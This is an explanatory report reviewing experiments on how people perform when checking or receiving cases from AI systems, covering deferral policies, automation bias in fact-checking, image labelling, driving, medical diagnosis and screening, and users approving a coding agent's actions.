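Some people expect a lot of AI before they use a particular system. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's supposed answers themselves to control the mistakes. At least a week earlier, about 1,230 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey.

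People with a more favourable view of AI let more mistakes through and were less accurate overall. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But nobody can assign attitudes at random, and people sceptical of AI may differ in other ways, such as being more careful.

The AI's high error rate also favoured the sceptics. Four of the seven answers that counted were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, and someone who accepted everything only 43%. Sceptics were also more likely to reject correct answers, so with an AI that got one answer in 100 wrong, the same suspicion could easily have made them less accurate than everyone else.

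Beck and colleagues also varied the AI's first three answers, which were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven answers. The result seems to conflict with the idea that people form a lasting view of a machine when they first encounter it, but some participants may not have realised that the early answers were wrong. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of mistakes they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

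Participants also rejected fewer answers when they had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected, which fits Dell'Acqua's argument about effort. The argument fits less well with the finding that a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, but the bonus was only 75 pence, and most participants could expect not to win it.

In *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026), 240 people chose whether to estimate someone's income bracket themselves or leave it to an AI. Before starting, they rated their own ability and the AI's. These ratings influenced how they judged each case, even when the researchers gave them more information about the data or the AI. People also tended to rate the AI more highly on individual cases than they had in general, but information about its performance removed this optimism. Gaps between their general and case-by-case ratings had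 more effect on how often they used the AI than on how well they did with it.

Spitzer and Holstein's result resembles the findings on how car automation is named and how drivers are trained to use it. Drivers' expectations changed whether they kept their hands on the wheel, but had no clear effect on how fast they reacted. A change in behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of worse performance.

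### Whether these drivers would have done better alone

Testing the full claim also requires a comparison with unaided drivers. Victor and colleagues had no such group, although it is hard to believe that 28% of people steering for themselves would drive into an object they were looking at. Singer and Jenness, Russell and colleagues, and Körber and colleagues also compared people using automation only with each other.

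Other researchers have compared automated driving with manual driving, but without varying what drivers expected. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment in which people supervising the car acted later, and closer to a collision, than people driving it themselves. According to Russell and colleagues, Merat and Jamson (2009) also found slower responses with automation. Most of their drivers braked only after an alarm sounded, but the researchers didn't establish whether the drivers had been waiting for it or had failed to notice the danger.

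These experiments make the critics' claim plausible for drivers who get no warning. Drivers supervising automation react later than manual drivers, and among people using automation, those who expect more of it sometimes react later than those who expect less. But part of the delay compared with manual driving could have other causes, such as boredom or the time it takes to put a foot back on the pedal.

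The low-trust drivers on the Swedish test track help to separate these causes. They had spent the same 30 minutes in the same car, with the same chance to become bored, and none of the 26 crashed. Boredom and being out of practice were evidently not enough by themselves to make many people crash, although with so few drivers, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 11%.

Drivers have a reason to wait for the car to act only while it still seems to be in control. A clear request for help removes that reason, which may be why the name AutonoDrive had so little measurable effect once the car started beeping. The request doesn't make up for having looked away, as drivers in Körber and colleagues' study found when they had to take over in an emergency. A content reviewer handling a deferred post isn't waiting for the system to act and hasn't looked away from something they were meant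 to be watching.

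## Experiments on cases the machine passes to people

Reviewers could judge the cases a machine passes to them less well than they would have without the machine, even if they aren't waiting for it to act. The earlier calculations assumed this doesn't happen, and several experiments now test that assumption.

### Telling people that the machine deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A model looks for animals and passes the photographs it is unsure about to a person. On past data, individual volunteers labelled 96.1% of photographs correctly and the model 97.2%. Passing only 1% of the photographs to people would reduce a month's human work from 302 hours to about three, and the combined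 system would still be more accurate than either alone.

But the volunteers had labelled the photographs without an AI. To see how people behave as backups, Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 photographs each, all of which the model had deferred. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both the note and the guess. The researchers chose photographs so that the model's guess was right exactly half the time.

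| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No note about deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Note that the model had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures on the right are calculated from the paper's averages. When the model's guess was hidden, knowing that the model had deferred raised people's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people realised the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people spent looking.

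It is also possible that leaving out the note lowered accuracy. Participants didn't know that the model had deferred every photograph, so they may have assumed that the ones without a note were easy. In that case, the note only restored the care they would normally have taken. Either way, people did better when they knew that the model needed help, the opposite of expecting it to work autonomously. The experiment had no group that worked without any mention of AI, so it can't show whether 61.9% is above or below what people would score unaided.

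Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would appear with every kind of image or user. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better with the note, although the combinations of messages affected them slightly differently.

### Why the machine's guess can do harm

When the model was wrong, people were right 50.6% of the time with no message and 41.9% of the time when they saw only its guess, a drop of 8.7 points. When the model was right, seeing the guess raised their accuracy from about 66% by a smaller amount, 5.1 points.

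People struggled with the same photographs as the model, which helps explain why accuracy fell as low as 41.9%. Even before seeing the model's guess, they did no better than chance on the photographs it had misread, and seeing the wrong guess pushed their accuracy below 50%. People also relied on the guess more when they were unsure. Seeing it raised their agreement with the model by about 12 points when their confidence was low, but by only 5 points when their confidence was high.

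Bondi and colleagues argue that shared errors also explain why the model's guess lowered accuracy overall. When the model was right, most people already agreed with it, so its guess had few mistakes to correct. When the model was wrong, about half of people's answers were right, and its guess could spoil them. Consistent with this account, the guess on balance corrected about 15% of the wrong answers in the first case and spoiled about 17% of the right answers in the second.

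However, shared errors were probably not the main cause of the overall loss. Suppose the machine's guess sways a fixed share, q, of the people who would otherwise disagree with it. In a yes-or-no task, accuracy then changes by q(m − h), where m is the machine's accuracy on these cases and h is the person's. This holds however much their errors overlap. Here, m was 50%, h was 58.4% and q was about 16%, which gives a loss of 1.4 points. The actual loss was about 1.8 points. Shared errors may explain the difference, since people were slightly easier to sway when the machine was wrong.

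If that is right, showing the guess does harm in cases where the person is more accurate than the machine, which are the cases a good deferral rule sends to people. The participants also had reason to trust the guess too much, because the model had been right on nine of their ten practice photographs.

Showing people the machine's evidence may be safer than showing them its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work.

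The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People working unaided were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help made a statistically significant improvement. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The quotations alone helped when the verdict was correct and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

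In a later round, once people had more practice, unaided checkers were much more accurate, and even the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing all the AI's work, including its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than working unaided. The harm on these cases came from what people saw of the AI's work, not from the AI passing the cases to them.

### When most deferred cases have the same answer

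Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". All participants knew that an AI had passed the pictures on because it seemed better to involve a person. One group saw 50% smooth galaxies, another 90% and the third 10%. The pictures all came from the same collection, so the lopsided sets weren't made up of harder galaxies.

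| Mix of galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the others. People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. Because that kind made up most of their pictures, their overall accuracy was about ten points lower. This is the opposite of the rare-target effect described earlier, in which people miss the less common kind.

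Pesenti and colleagues think people's expectations may be responsible. A student who has answered "B" to five questions in a row may start to doubt the sixth "B", even if it is right. Psychologists call this the *test-taker's effect*. The participants may likewise have expected a fairly even mix of answers and begun to doubt themselves when the same one kept coming up.

Their answers were closer to an even mix than the pictures were. Based on the accuracy figures, people whose pictures were 90% smooth galaxies answered "smooth" about 57% of the time. If they had judged each picture as accurately as the half-and-half group, they would have answered "smooth" about 67% of the time.

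The researchers also looked at changes in people's answers from one picture to the next. In the lopsided groups, but not the half-and-half group, changes were less likely to be right after a long run of identical answers. This analysis was exploratory, and the pattern could appear even if runs didn't influence anyone. When 90% of galaxies are smooth, a change to "smooth" is nearly always right and a change to "non-smooth" is usually wrong. Longer runs are more often runs of "smooth", so they more often end with a change to "non-smooth".

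Contrast could also explain the result, since a galaxy with a faint irregularity might look non-smooth after many perfectly smooth ones. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy didn't change over the 150 pictures. Telling some participants the true mix in advance would be a better test of the expectation account. If they then did as well as the half-and-half group, expectations would be the likely cause.

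Lopsided queues can easily arise in practice. Pesenti and colleagues trained models on sets of galaxy pictures in which one kind of galaxy was increasingly scarce. As that kind became scarcer, its share of the deferred pictures rose from about half to about 90% with two of the three deferral methods they tried.

A ten-point fall is large, but it wouldn't necessarily make deferral harmful. If the reviewer's accuracy in the earlier sorting example fell from 75% to 65%, the team would still do better than either the machine alone or unaided people. The result also doesn't directly support the critics' claim, because the expectation here concerns the mix of cases, not whether the machine can cope alone.

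### Whether people do better on the machine's difficult cases

Deferring to people helps only if they do better than the AI on the cases it passes to them, and in Jain and colleagues' experiment they did. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, people scored 71.3% and the AI scored 60.5%.

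Using the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people could see the AI's quotations. The researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best, so these gains may be slightly exaggerated. A majority vote is also expensive because several people must check each sentence.

Jain then directed a broader study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), to test whether this result extended to other kinds of work. It compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions covering factual research, long texts, graduate-level science and signs of deception by AI systems.

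On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, the model scored 37.7%, individual people scored 28.4%, and a majority vote of people scored 35.2%. Neither of the people's scores differed significantly from the model's. Across a full test set of 952 questions, the model scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best combination of the two scored 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

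On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and the majority of people were right, so perfectly dividing the questions between the model and people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model's confidence was a poor guide for finding those questions. On the questions about deception, it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

The subject matter probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Ordinary people can look up a fact, and on the 20 low-confidence questions that required factual research, the majority vote got nine right (45%) and Xu and colleagues' model got six (30%). The gap is only three questions, but it points in the same direction as Jain and colleagues' result. On 11 low-confidence questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, neither the model nor the majority vote got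 any right. Experts might have done much better, but sending such questions to people without specialist knowledge wastes their time.

When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but this help didn't solve the problem. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had right and by only 5.3 points on those it had wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People were mostly adopting the model's right answers, so they added little to what it could do alone.

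### Who should hand work to whom

People could also choose which cases to keep and which to give to the machine. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested both arrangements in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* by asking people to match each of 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects to one of ten labels. Some people worked alone, while others could hand any photograph to an image-recognition model. In a third condition, the model handed photographs to people when its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

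| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who can hand photographs to the model | 74.0% |
| Model alone | 77.0% |
| Model, which hands photographs to people | 87.0% |

The model was much better at choosing what to hand over. Of the 146 people paired with it in the last arrangement, only three made the result worse than the model's alone. Perfect assignment would have given about 90%, so the simple confidence rule achieved most of the possible gain.

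People were willing to use the model. In a second experiment, the researchers advised some of them to hand the model every photograph they weren't certain about. They handed over 34% of photographs, compared with 13% in a group without the advice, but their accuracy was still only 76.7%. Automatically handing over the photographs they were unsure about gave an accuracy of 77.5%, which was not significantly better than the model alone.

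Their difficulty was judging when they were likely to be right. On fairly easy photographs, people felt less certain about the ones that others often got wrong. On difficult photographs, their certainty was almost unrelated to how hard the photograph was. In a later experiment, showing people the right answer and the model's answer after each photograph didn't help. This could also be a problem for monitors, who have to judge when they know better than the machine.

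The 87% figure needs some caution because Fügener and colleagues calculated it after the people in that arrangement had labelled all 100 photographs. Those people didn't know that the model would use only some of their answers. Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also combined answers afterwards. Such calculations assume that people would do just as well if they received only the difficult cases and knew why.

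There is some evidence that people enjoy being given the cases an AI passes on. Pesenti and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) in which people who received cases an AI had deferred felt more capable and more satisfied with the task than people who received a random selection. Jain and colleagues also cite this experiment as evidence that delegation can make image classification more accurate than when an AI works alone. Cases difficult for a machine may be easy for people, so receiving many of them need not be discouraging.

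### Finding the best division of work

There are too many ways to divide work between people and AI to test them all. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) developed a method for finding the best one from a single experiment. The researchers asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and also saw an AI's estimate, x, of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers took these estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, and adjusted them to be well calibrated.

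The method uses V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the estimate x. Someone who follows the AI is right with probability x if x is above 0.5, and 1 − x if it is below. The best policy therefore passes a statement to a person when V(x) is higher than both x and 1 − x, and otherwise lets the AI decide.

The designer only needs to know one thing about people's behavior, which is how often they are right at each value of x. V(x) measures this, so economists call it a *sufficient statistic* here. People might distrust the AI, make less effort or misjudge their own knowledge, but the designer doesn't have to separate these causes.

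In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. But when the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI. At 81%, for example, they were right about 79% of the time, compared with 81% for the AI.

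People who saw x could have matched the AI by copying it, but they did worse, mainly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29% were true. They overruled the AI too often, so following it too readily was not their main problem.

V(x) also shows whether people should see the AI's estimate. Suppose half the statements have an x of 0.24 and half have an x of 0.81. People who see these figures are right about 73% of the time on the first half and 79% on the second, or 76% on average. If they know only the average x, about 0.53, V(x) predicts that they will be right about 63% of the time. Sharing the estimate helps whenever V(x) is *convex*, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl, as it roughly did here.

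Agarwal and colleagues then tested several policies on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with its estimates | 74.9% |

The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and pass the rest to people with the AI's estimate. It was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and six points more accurate than people working without the AI's estimates. Once the AI handled the cases where it was confident, sharing its estimates on the rest made almost no difference. Bondi and colleagues found that showing people the AI's guess did harm, but people can at least see from a calibrated estimate near 0.5 that the AI is uncertain.

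This experiment tested real deferral, unlike the calculations in the previous studies. Under the best policy, people received only statements the AI was unsure about. Accuracy was 74.9%, very close to the 75.1% predicted from the first experiment, in which these statements were mixed with easier ones. Receiving only uncertain cases therefore seems to have made little difference to how well people judged them. But each person judged just eight statements under each policy, too few to reveal the effects of boredom or long runs of similar cases.

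The method assumes that V(x) is the same under every policy, which wasn't quite true. People without the AI's estimates did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people, so people's accuracy depended on more than the estimate they saw. The error was too small to change which policy was best.

### How much effort people saved

Agarwal and colleagues also measured whether people put in less effort when they could see the AI's estimates. They recorded how long people took, whether they clicked on a search link and whether they reported using other sources. All three measures were roughly a tenth lower than for people who couldn't see the estimates. The drop was larger when the AI was confident. In the first experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave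 it a 50% chance of being true.

This saving reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right using only what they had found out for themselves. Seeing the AI's estimates lowered that figure by 0.1 points overall and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated very likely to be false, but the best policy leaves those statements to the AI anyway. Deferral therefore avoids much of the problem, because people aren't asked to check the cases where they are most tempted to save effort.

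### What remains for people as models improve

Because V(x) describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could combine it with a newer AI's estimates without running another experiment. In August 2026 they did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that year, using 5,000 of the statements and giving the model web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
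| Predicted accuracy if people decide every case with its estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Predicted accuracy of the best policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases passed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People added 2.3 points to what the older model could achieve alone, but they add only about 0.4 to what the newer one can. Gaining one more right answer would now take roughly 35 reviews, compared with 20 before. At the first experiment's average of 47 seconds per statement, 35 reviews would take nearly half an hour.

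If people decided every case, accuracy would now be more than three percentage points lower than with the AI alone, but still far higher than the 68.9% that people achieved without the AI's estimates. As the AI improves, human review becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy.

The estimate assumes that people would treat the newer model's figures as they treated GPT-4o's in 2024. People who know they are working with a much better AI might check less, which could lower V(x), or overrule the AI less often, which could raise V(x). The model's accuracy may also be higher than 86.4%. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that sample is representative, people have even less to add.

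The statements that the newer model passes to people account for only about a third of its errors, because most are near the edge of the range in which people do better than the model, where it is still right about two-thirds of the time. Even if people judged all of these statements perfectly, overall accuracy would rise only to about 91%, because nobody would review the others.

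## Professionals who check AI output: medicine and software agents

Few participants in the experiments so far were experts at the task. A doctor or an experienced data analyst knows far more about the work and should notice a machine's mistakes more easily. Hospitals and software firms depend on this whenever they ask a professional to check an AI's output.

In most of the medical experiments, the AI gives an answer on every case and the professional makes the final decision. Like Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, these experiments therefore reveal little about how expecting the AI to work autonomously affects people, but they can show whether expertise protects professionals from the AI's mistakes.

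### Nurses with misleading predictions

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a test of AI tools that help nurses recognise patients who are about to need emergency care. The researchers also describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The participants worked without AI, with the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting important data, or with both.

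Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergency patients from the others. Suppose that nurses without AI rate emergency patients four points higher on average. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points, and a 100% loss would close it. A 120% loss would reverse it, so nurses would be slightly more worried about the patients who were fine.

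The participants handled many of these cases easily without AI. In the earlier experiment with Serengeti photographs, people struggled with the same pictures as the model, so they had little knowledge to correct it with. Here they had the knowledge, but lost that advantage when the prediction was misleading. In follow-up analyses, the researchers found that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They found no sign that participants had stopped trying, so laziness doesn't seem to explain the result.

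Notes highlighting some of the patient's data didn't solve the problem either. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, and showing them alone had a weaker version of the same effect. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, quotations without a verdict did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Perhaps highlighting only some of a patient's data already suggests a conclusion.

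Whether the AI would do more harm than good depends on how often it misleads, as with the aid in Skitka's flight simulator. If nurses saw only the best and worst kinds of prediction, the gains and losses would balance when somewhere between 31% and 41% of predictions were misleading. A hospital would probably abandon a tool that bad, but a better one could still do harm overall, since missing an emergency is usually much worse than worrying about a healthy patient. In an Ohio State news release, Morey similarly argues that the people and the AI together must "be able to cope with a poor-performing AI algorithm".

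### A heart-sound AI that gets worse

An AI that a hospital has tested thoroughly might still malfunction months later. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 people they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI they had been told was 96% accurate.

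The AI was in fact right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which was another sign that something was broken. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

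Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people who judged the same recordings without its advice, so once the AI was inaccurate enough, trained people did worse with it than without it.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer showed no sign of helping, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

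In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with the AI was right. A score of 52% therefore means that people ended up agreeing with 48% of the AI's wrong answers, even though they had already formed their own opinion. Their first answers were about as accurate as in the earlier blocks, so their final accuracy fell because they changed right answers to match the AI.

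Participants seem to have doubted themselves more readily than the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own first answers fell from block to block even though their accuracy didn't. Their trust in the AI also fell, but later. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Someone who believes an AI is 96% accurate can reasonably conclude from repeated disagreements that they are bad at interpreting heart sounds.

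That explanation remains a guess, because the researchers told everyone the same figure. To show that the 96% figure caused the harm, they would need a second group that was given a more modest description of the AI. The unaided baseline is also imperfect, because it comes from the first answers of the people who judged first. They knew that a second opinion was coming and may have tried less hard than someone working alone. If so, the real harm was larger than it looks.

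Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary listing four things clinicians need if their oversight is to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Schlicker and colleagues' participants could replay each recording and overrule the AI as often as they liked. They lacked only the knowledge that the AI had broken, which a doctor seeing one patient at a time would find it hard to discover. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of looking for faults, because these organisations can compare results across many patients.

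### How much training helps

Some evidence suggests that expertise partly protects people from being misled by AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI that explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Fluent but wrong explanations still influenced people with clinical training, but much less than they influenced people without it.

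Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to make them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on the abilities and flaws of language models and how to evaluate their output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

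Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups had good advice on three of the six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only on the other three, it lowered them by an average of about 28 points. The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to flawed advice. But all the doctors had taken the course and received AI recommendations, so the trial can't show whether the training made them less vulnerable, or whether they would have scored below 73.3% without AI.

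Computer aids may even do the most harm to the work of the most skilled people. The Transmitter describes research in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without an older computer aid. The six best readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers with the aid. Six is a very small group, but the result makes sense, because a machine that sways everyone by the same amount does the most harm to the people who outperform it by the most.

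*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that doctors also often dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and that clinical experience may make this more likely. Simply training hospital staff to be more suspicious of AI could therefore cause as many errors as it prevents.

### Breast screening, where the arrangement worked

The best evidence for combining doctors with AI comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a scan that worries either of them usually goes to a joint discussion. About six in every thousand women screened turn out to have cancer, so almost all the mammograms radiologists read are of healthy breasts.

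The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. The software marked some scans as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net" for scans it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist was about to pass one of these as normal, a warning appeared, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to look again. The radiologist could still disagree.

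The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to give each scan a risk score, which determined how many radiologists read it. Most scans got one reader, and those with the highest scores got two. The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this system or to the usual two readers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| PRAIM: women called back per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
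| MASAI: cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| MASAI: cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In MASAI, the radiologists did this with 44% fewer readings. The last row of the table, from results published in January 2026, covers cancers that appeared between two screenings, which are often ones the first screening missed. This is a stricter test than the number of cancers found, because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. The difference between 1.55 and 1.76 could be due to chance, so the trial shows that the AI system was no worse on this measure, and perhaps better.

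PRAIM is weaker evidence because its radiologists chose when to use the AI. The researchers adjusted for differences between the two sets of scans, but if radiologists tended to use the AI for women who were more likely to have cancer, the adjustment may not have fully corrected for that. The safety net gives more direct evidence. It led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of those in the AI group. Subtracting them leaves a detection rate of about 5.9 per 1,000, close to the rate without AI. The actual rate without the safety net would have been somewhat higher, since the second radiologist would have caught some of the 204.

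### Why screening differs from the heart-sound experiment

A person read every scan in both studies. The software could label a scan as normal or send it to one reader instead of two, but it couldn't clear a woman by itself. In the earlier sorting example, 180 confident errors went through because nobody looked at them. In these screening programmes, a radiologist had the chance to catch such errors, but could have missed them by trusting a "normal" label too much.

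The safety net also reverses the usual roles by making the machine the backup. The radiologist does the whole task, and the machine intervenes only when it detects a possible miss. A machine doesn't get bored after 5,000 healthy scans, so it is better suited to this role than a person is. The radiologist also stays in practice, which someone who handles only the cases the machine can't may not.

A false warning did little harm, because the radiologist only lost a little time looking at the suspicious area again, and colleagues could still decide against calling the woman back. The heart-sound AI could lead people to abandon a right answer in either direction, with nobody else to catch the mistake. That difference probably matters more than whether people judged before seeing the AI's answer, since half of the heart-sound participants also judged first.

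Another advantage of MASAI's sorting was that the second radiologist spent time on scans with high scores, which contain far more cancers than average. The experiments on visual search suggest that people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

Most importantly, the screening AI worked well. Neither study deliberately introduced faults to test how the radiologists would respond, so Schlicker and colleagues' results could still apply to a screening programme whose software developed a fault. The studies also compared whole systems, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from the warnings, the sorting, the second reader or the quality of the software.

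### Doctors who have grown used to AI

Colonoscopy is one of the few areas with evidence on what happens to doctors' own skill when they work with AI. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called polyps, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. An analysis of 43 clinical trials, cited by Knowable Magazine, found that examinations with AI revealed more polyps on average than those without it.

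In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it at the end of 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, so a drop of six percentage points in so short a time is worrying.

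The result may also be misleading because the researchers compared past records from two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the patients may have differed as well. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors were finding fewer of them. The last two possibilities would explain part of the drop without any loss of skill.

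Even if AI caused the whole decline, the reason may be a habit rather than lost skill. The doctors may have got used to the AI showing them where to look, and kept waiting for it on days when it was off. Three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise a growth after thousands of examinations. These records can't distinguish the two explanations, but a habit should be easier to reverse, so following the doctors for a few months after removing the AI would help to show which is right.

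Such a loss can also distort the unaided baseline. In these figures, detection after the centres introduced AI was about three points higher with it than without it, but about three points below the doctors' earlier results. If the drop was real, patients would be worse off than before even if the AI were always available.

### Approving what a software agent does

Software agents write code, run commands and change files, often over many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs its user's approval for each action unless they change the settings. This resembles deferral, because the agent stops until a person decides. But software sends a post to a content reviewer because its confidence is low, while an approval request often appears only because of the type of action. Most requests are therefore routine, and a request that needs careful review looks much like the others.

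In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that asking users to approve an agent's actions leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Every request also interrupts the user's own work. To judge a request properly, the user needs to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next, but agents produce this information faster than people can read it. Developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

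Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for new users, so their greater use of automatic approval isn't necessarily a sign of complacency.

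Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Instead of approving each step, they watch and intervene when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they have moved from deferral to monitoring. That may be sensible for someone who approves almost everything anyway, but it also puts them in the position of the supervising driver, who has to notice a failure without being asked.

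The records can't show how many of the agent's mistakes users caught by interrupting it, or how many they missed. In 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic analysed, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had nothing to do with a mistake, such as when users already had all the help they needed. People doing more ambitious work might also interrupt more because more goes wrong.

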